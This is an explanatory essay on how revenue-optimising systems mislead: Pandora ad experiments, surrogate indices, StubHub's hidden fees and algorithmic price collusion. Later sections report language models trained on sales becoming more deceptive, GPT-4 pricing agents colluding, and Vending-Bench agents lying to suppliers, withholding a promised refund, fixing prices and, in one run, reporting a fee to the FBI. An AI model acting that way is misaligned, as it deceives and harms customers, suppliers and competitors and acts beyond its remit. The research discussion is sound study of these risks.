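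More ads also led some people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription. Each extra ad per hour raised the chance of subscribing by 0.14 percentage points and the chance of leaving Pandora by 0.34 points. In a second experiment with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that subscriptions levelled off in under six months, while listening took more than a year to do so. A six-month test would record almost all the new subscriptions but only part of the lost listening.

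Records of past behaviour would have been an even worse guide than a short test. Pandora limited how often one person could hear the same ad, so people who listened all day sometimes ran out of eligible ads. Heavy listening therefore lowered the number of ads per hour, which made ads look more damaging than they were. One standard statistical method overestimated the effect of ads on listening time threefold. In past records, more ads also appeared to reduce subscriptions, but in the experiment they increased them. An optimiser that learned only from such records could move a setting in the wrong direction.

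### How often short tests mislead

Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how often an effect changes direction over time. Most thought this was rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

The experts named three common exceptions: changes to the quality of content, aggressive charging in games, and pricing. When Facebook removed some quality controls from its ranking system for a random group of users, their activity was higher by most measures after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.

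These exceptions matter a great deal for automated optimisation because the reassuring figures describe changes that employees proposed, and employees rarely suggest making a product worse on purpose. A loop that searches for revenue does not exclude such changes, and degrading quality or charging more aggressively are among the easiest ways to raise revenue in a short test. The sample of long experiments is also biased, because teams tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large.

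### The surrogate index

A firm that can't wait a year for results can try to predict them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes, called surrogates, into one forecast. Let Y be the long-term outcome, S the early outcomes and X what the firm knew about a customer before the test. From past data, the firm estimates

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

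the average long-term outcome for customers with early outcomes s and characteristics x. In a new randomised test,

estimated long-term effect = average μ in the treatment group − average μ in the control group.

Suppose past data show that each extra dollar spent in the first two weeks predicts $1.50 more profit over a year, and each extra visit predicts $3 more. A new design raises early spending by $0.40 but lowers visits by 0.3. The estimated effect on profit over the year is (0.40 × 1.50) − (0.3 × 3) = −$0.30, so an optimiser using the index would reject the design, even though it raises early revenue.

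The method relies on three assumptions. The test must assign customers fairly, as randomisation does. *Surrogacy* requires that, once the early outcomes and prior characteristics are known, knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the long-term outcome. Roughly, the whole long-term effect must pass through the early outcomes. *Comparability* requires that the early outcomes predict the long-term outcome in the new test just as they did in the past data. Surrogacy and comparability can't be checked with the data the method uses, because nobody has yet seen the long-term outcome in the new test.

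Athey and colleagues give an example of how the method can fail. With informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait ad attracts clicks from people who don't want the product, so an index that uses only clicks will overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site reduces the error, but an optimiser that targets the index could then favour pages that waste visitors' time, which would be an instance of Goodhart's law.

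Sigerson and colleagues mention a similar problem with notifications. A firm might find that people who are active seven days after joining tend to be active after 60 days. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise seven-day activity without creating the habit that this activity used to indicate.

The method can work well when the early outcomes capture most of the effect. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up data. Outcomes from the first six quarters were enough to predict the programme's average effect on employment over the nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than direct measurement gave.

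Netflix tried the method on 200 of its own tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) reports a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%, meaning that 79% of the changes approved using the index would also have passed on two-month results, and that the index identified 65% of the changes that would have passed. If few changes pass on two-month results, these figures are compatible with the 95% agreement Sigerson and colleagues report. For example, if 20 of the 200 passed, the index would identify 13, miss seven and wrongly approve three or four, which is about 95% agreement. Even two months is short compared with the year Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

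A permanent change is particularly difficult to evaluate because it continues to affect people after the early measurements end. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains that surrogacy would require a price discount to affect later revenue and retention only through outcomes already observed, such as what customers read and spent in the first weeks. A price rise might not meet this condition, because a customer who feels cheated may behave normally until the renewal date.

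Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They propose predicting a new test's effect on day 55 from its effects in the first 20 days, using past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path. This method avoids the surrogacy assumption but needs many completed long experiments, which few firms have. It may also fail for changes unlike any in the past experiments, which an optimiser that searches widely is likely to find.

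### Fees disclosed at checkout

All of these methods help a firm predict its own income, but they do not measure whether customers are better off. The clearest example is an experiment that the ticket-resale site StubHub ran in August 2015. Half of its US visitors saw the full price from the start, while the other half did not see StubHub's fee of about 15% until the checkout page. Several million people took part.

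*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) found that showing the fee late raised revenue per visitor by almost 21%. Visitors were 14% more likely to buy, and those who bought spent about 5% more, partly because they chose better seats. The fee evidently surprised many visitors. Of those who reached the last step, only 19% of the visitors shown the fee late completed the purchase, compared with 33% of those who had seen the full price throughout. But total sales still rose because many more people had started to buy.

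There was little sign that showing fees late would hurt StubHub in the long run. Buyers who had seen fees late were 3% less likely to abandon the site over the following year, although Blake and colleagues could not follow visitors who never logged in. Even people who had visited at least ten times spent 15% more when fees were shown late, so experience protected them only to a limited extent. After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late.

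Revenue was therefore a reasonably good guide to the firm's interest, and the experiment was large and well designed, but customers bore the cost. Someone willing to pay $100 in total might choose a ticket listed at $100, discover at checkout that it cost $115, and buy it anyway instead of starting the search again. Some buyers may have been pleased with their better seats, and the experiment did not measure satisfaction. But people chose differently when they knew the full price from the start, which is good evidence that many would not have chosen to spend the extra money.

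Steven Tadelis, one of the researchers, said he could think of no good reason to allow last-second fees. *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021) reports that Canada had banned them for tickets and that its competition authority had fined Ticketmaster $4 million in 2019. Deceptive Design, a website about manipulative interfaces, reports that the attorney general of Washington, D.C. sued StubHub over hidden fees in August 2024. In May 2025, a federal rule began requiring US ticket sellers to show the total price upfront. An optimiser can follow such a rule as a constraint, but it would never have adopted one on the basis of StubHub's revenue data.

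### Models trained to sell

StubHub's staff thought of hiding the fee and then tested it. A language model trained to maximise sales can come up with misleading tactics that nobody proposed. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic products:

1. A model wrote two pitches from the same product description.
2. Twenty simulated customers, each a language model playing a different character, chose the one they preferred.
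3. The researchers trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.
4. They tested the trained model on other products, and a separate language model checked whether its pitches misrepresented them.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
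| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3-point gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

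The results are weak evidence that deception increases sales. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation but almost no increase in sales. If the test used one pitch for each of its 1,024 products, the rise from 0.91% to 1.43% is from about nine misleading pitches to 15, which could be chance. El and Zou found larger effects in other tasks, but not consistently. When they trained the models to win attention on social media, disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% of Llama's.

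Simulating customers also leaves out most of what happens after a sale. Simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't find out that the pitch was false, return the item, write a bad review or shop elsewhere next time. A model trained on their choices learns only what persuades them to buy. A real firm might lose money on the same pitches, in which case optimising the metric would hurt the firm as well as its customers.

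El and Zou compared one result with human judgements. People chose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted people's first impressions well. But the participants did not spend their own money or use the products, so the comparison does not measure returns or repeat business.

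### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Revenue can also rise because competition weakens. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,500 that day, but its rival then cuts prices too, and both earn $600 a day for the next five days. The first station gains $500 on the first day and loses $2,000 over the next five, so it does better to keep its price high. If both owners work this out, they can keep prices high without ever speaking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion.

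Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn this behaviour. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, p) of the present and future profit from charging price p when the prices in the last period were s. After each period it updates the estimate:

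Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × max Q(s′, p′)].

Here s′ is the new pair of prices, the maximum is over the possible next prices p′, α sets the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

In simulated markets with two sellers, the pricing algorithms typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over normal competition. In the main set-up, this share fell from about 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. When one of two algorithms was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. This suggests that the algorithms had learned to discourage undercutting, and had not simply failed to discover lower prices.

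A firm's pricing experiments may not reveal how rivals will respond. If it tests a higher price on a small random share of its customers, rivals may not notice. When it charges all its customers that price, rivals may raise their prices too, which is a case of performative prediction.

#### Evidence from German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Profit margins rose after adoption, but not at stations without local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software.

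An earlier version of the study, from 2020, found that margins rose 28% in areas with two stations when both adopted the software, and did not change when only one did. Margins began to rise about a year after adoption, which would fit algorithms that slowly learned not to undercut each other. Stations without competitors did not gain, as they should have if the software had only helped each station understand its customers better. The main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and could not see how it set prices.

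#### Language models and the dispute over speed

Some economists doubt that this kind of learning is a practical danger. Calvano's algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and at one price change a day, 500,000 periods would take almost 1,400 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator instead, but it would have to predict how its rivals' algorithms behave. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that high prices can also come from algorithms that stop exploring too early. If so, better algorithms might set lower prices.

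The argument about speed is weaker for language models, because their training gives them a lot of information about business before they set their first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Prices rose well above the competitive level.

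The models set higher prices when told not to undermine profitability than when reminded that lower prices usually bring more sales. With the first instruction, their notes also showed more concern about starting a price war. The markets were simulated, with few sellers and stable demand, so the results show that quick tacit collusion is possible, but not how common it is among real shops.

#### The law on algorithmic pricing

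US antitrust law prohibits agreements to fix prices, but it generally doesn't prohibit firms from independently charging high prices, even if each firm expects the others to do the same. Firms whose algorithms learn tacit collusion on their own may therefore not be breaking the law. Most of the legal action has instead concerned competitors that use the same software.

In August 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using their confidential data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using rivals' current confidential data to recommend rents and from training its models on data less than a year old. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely because each bought the same pricing software.

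New York and California have gone further. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into following the algorithm's recommended prices. Neither law clearly covers two separate algorithms that learn to keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices.

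### AI agents running a vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test by the company Andon Labs, gives a single AI agent control of a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, emails suppliers, sets prices and pays $2 a day to keep its machine in place. Its score is the value of the business at the end.

The main problem in early 2025 was a lack of competence. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for a human who tried the task once. But its results varied widely. In one run, it wrongly concluded that the business had failed, decided to close it, and reported the continuing $2 charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

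A year later, agents made more money but treated other people worse. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 ended a newer version of the simulation with an average of about $8,000, up from the previous record of about $5,500. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it. It also lied to suppliers to get better prices, for example by claiming to buy only from them.

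In a version with several competing agents, it persuaded its rivals to charge the same prices and sold goods at a large mark-up to one that had run out of stock. Unlike the behaviour of Calvano's algorithms, the price-fixing was an explicit agreement of the kind antitrust law has long prohibited.

The test is weak evidence of how often an agent would do these things in a real shop. The instructions invited ruthless behaviour, and some of the agent's remarks suggested that it knew it was in a simulation. As with El and Zou's customers, the people it cheated could do little to hurt its score. In a real business, lawsuits and lost customers might make some of these tactics unprofitable, but StubHub's late disclosure of fees shows that a firm cannot count on this.

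Some of the harm would have been easy to measure. A script could compare the refunds an agent promises with the payments it makes, and reject any run in which they differ. Checking whether the agent lied to a supplier would require someone to read its emails and know the facts. If customers pay too much because several agents have stopped competing, the overcharging may not be visible in any one firm's records, since each firm sees only its own sales.
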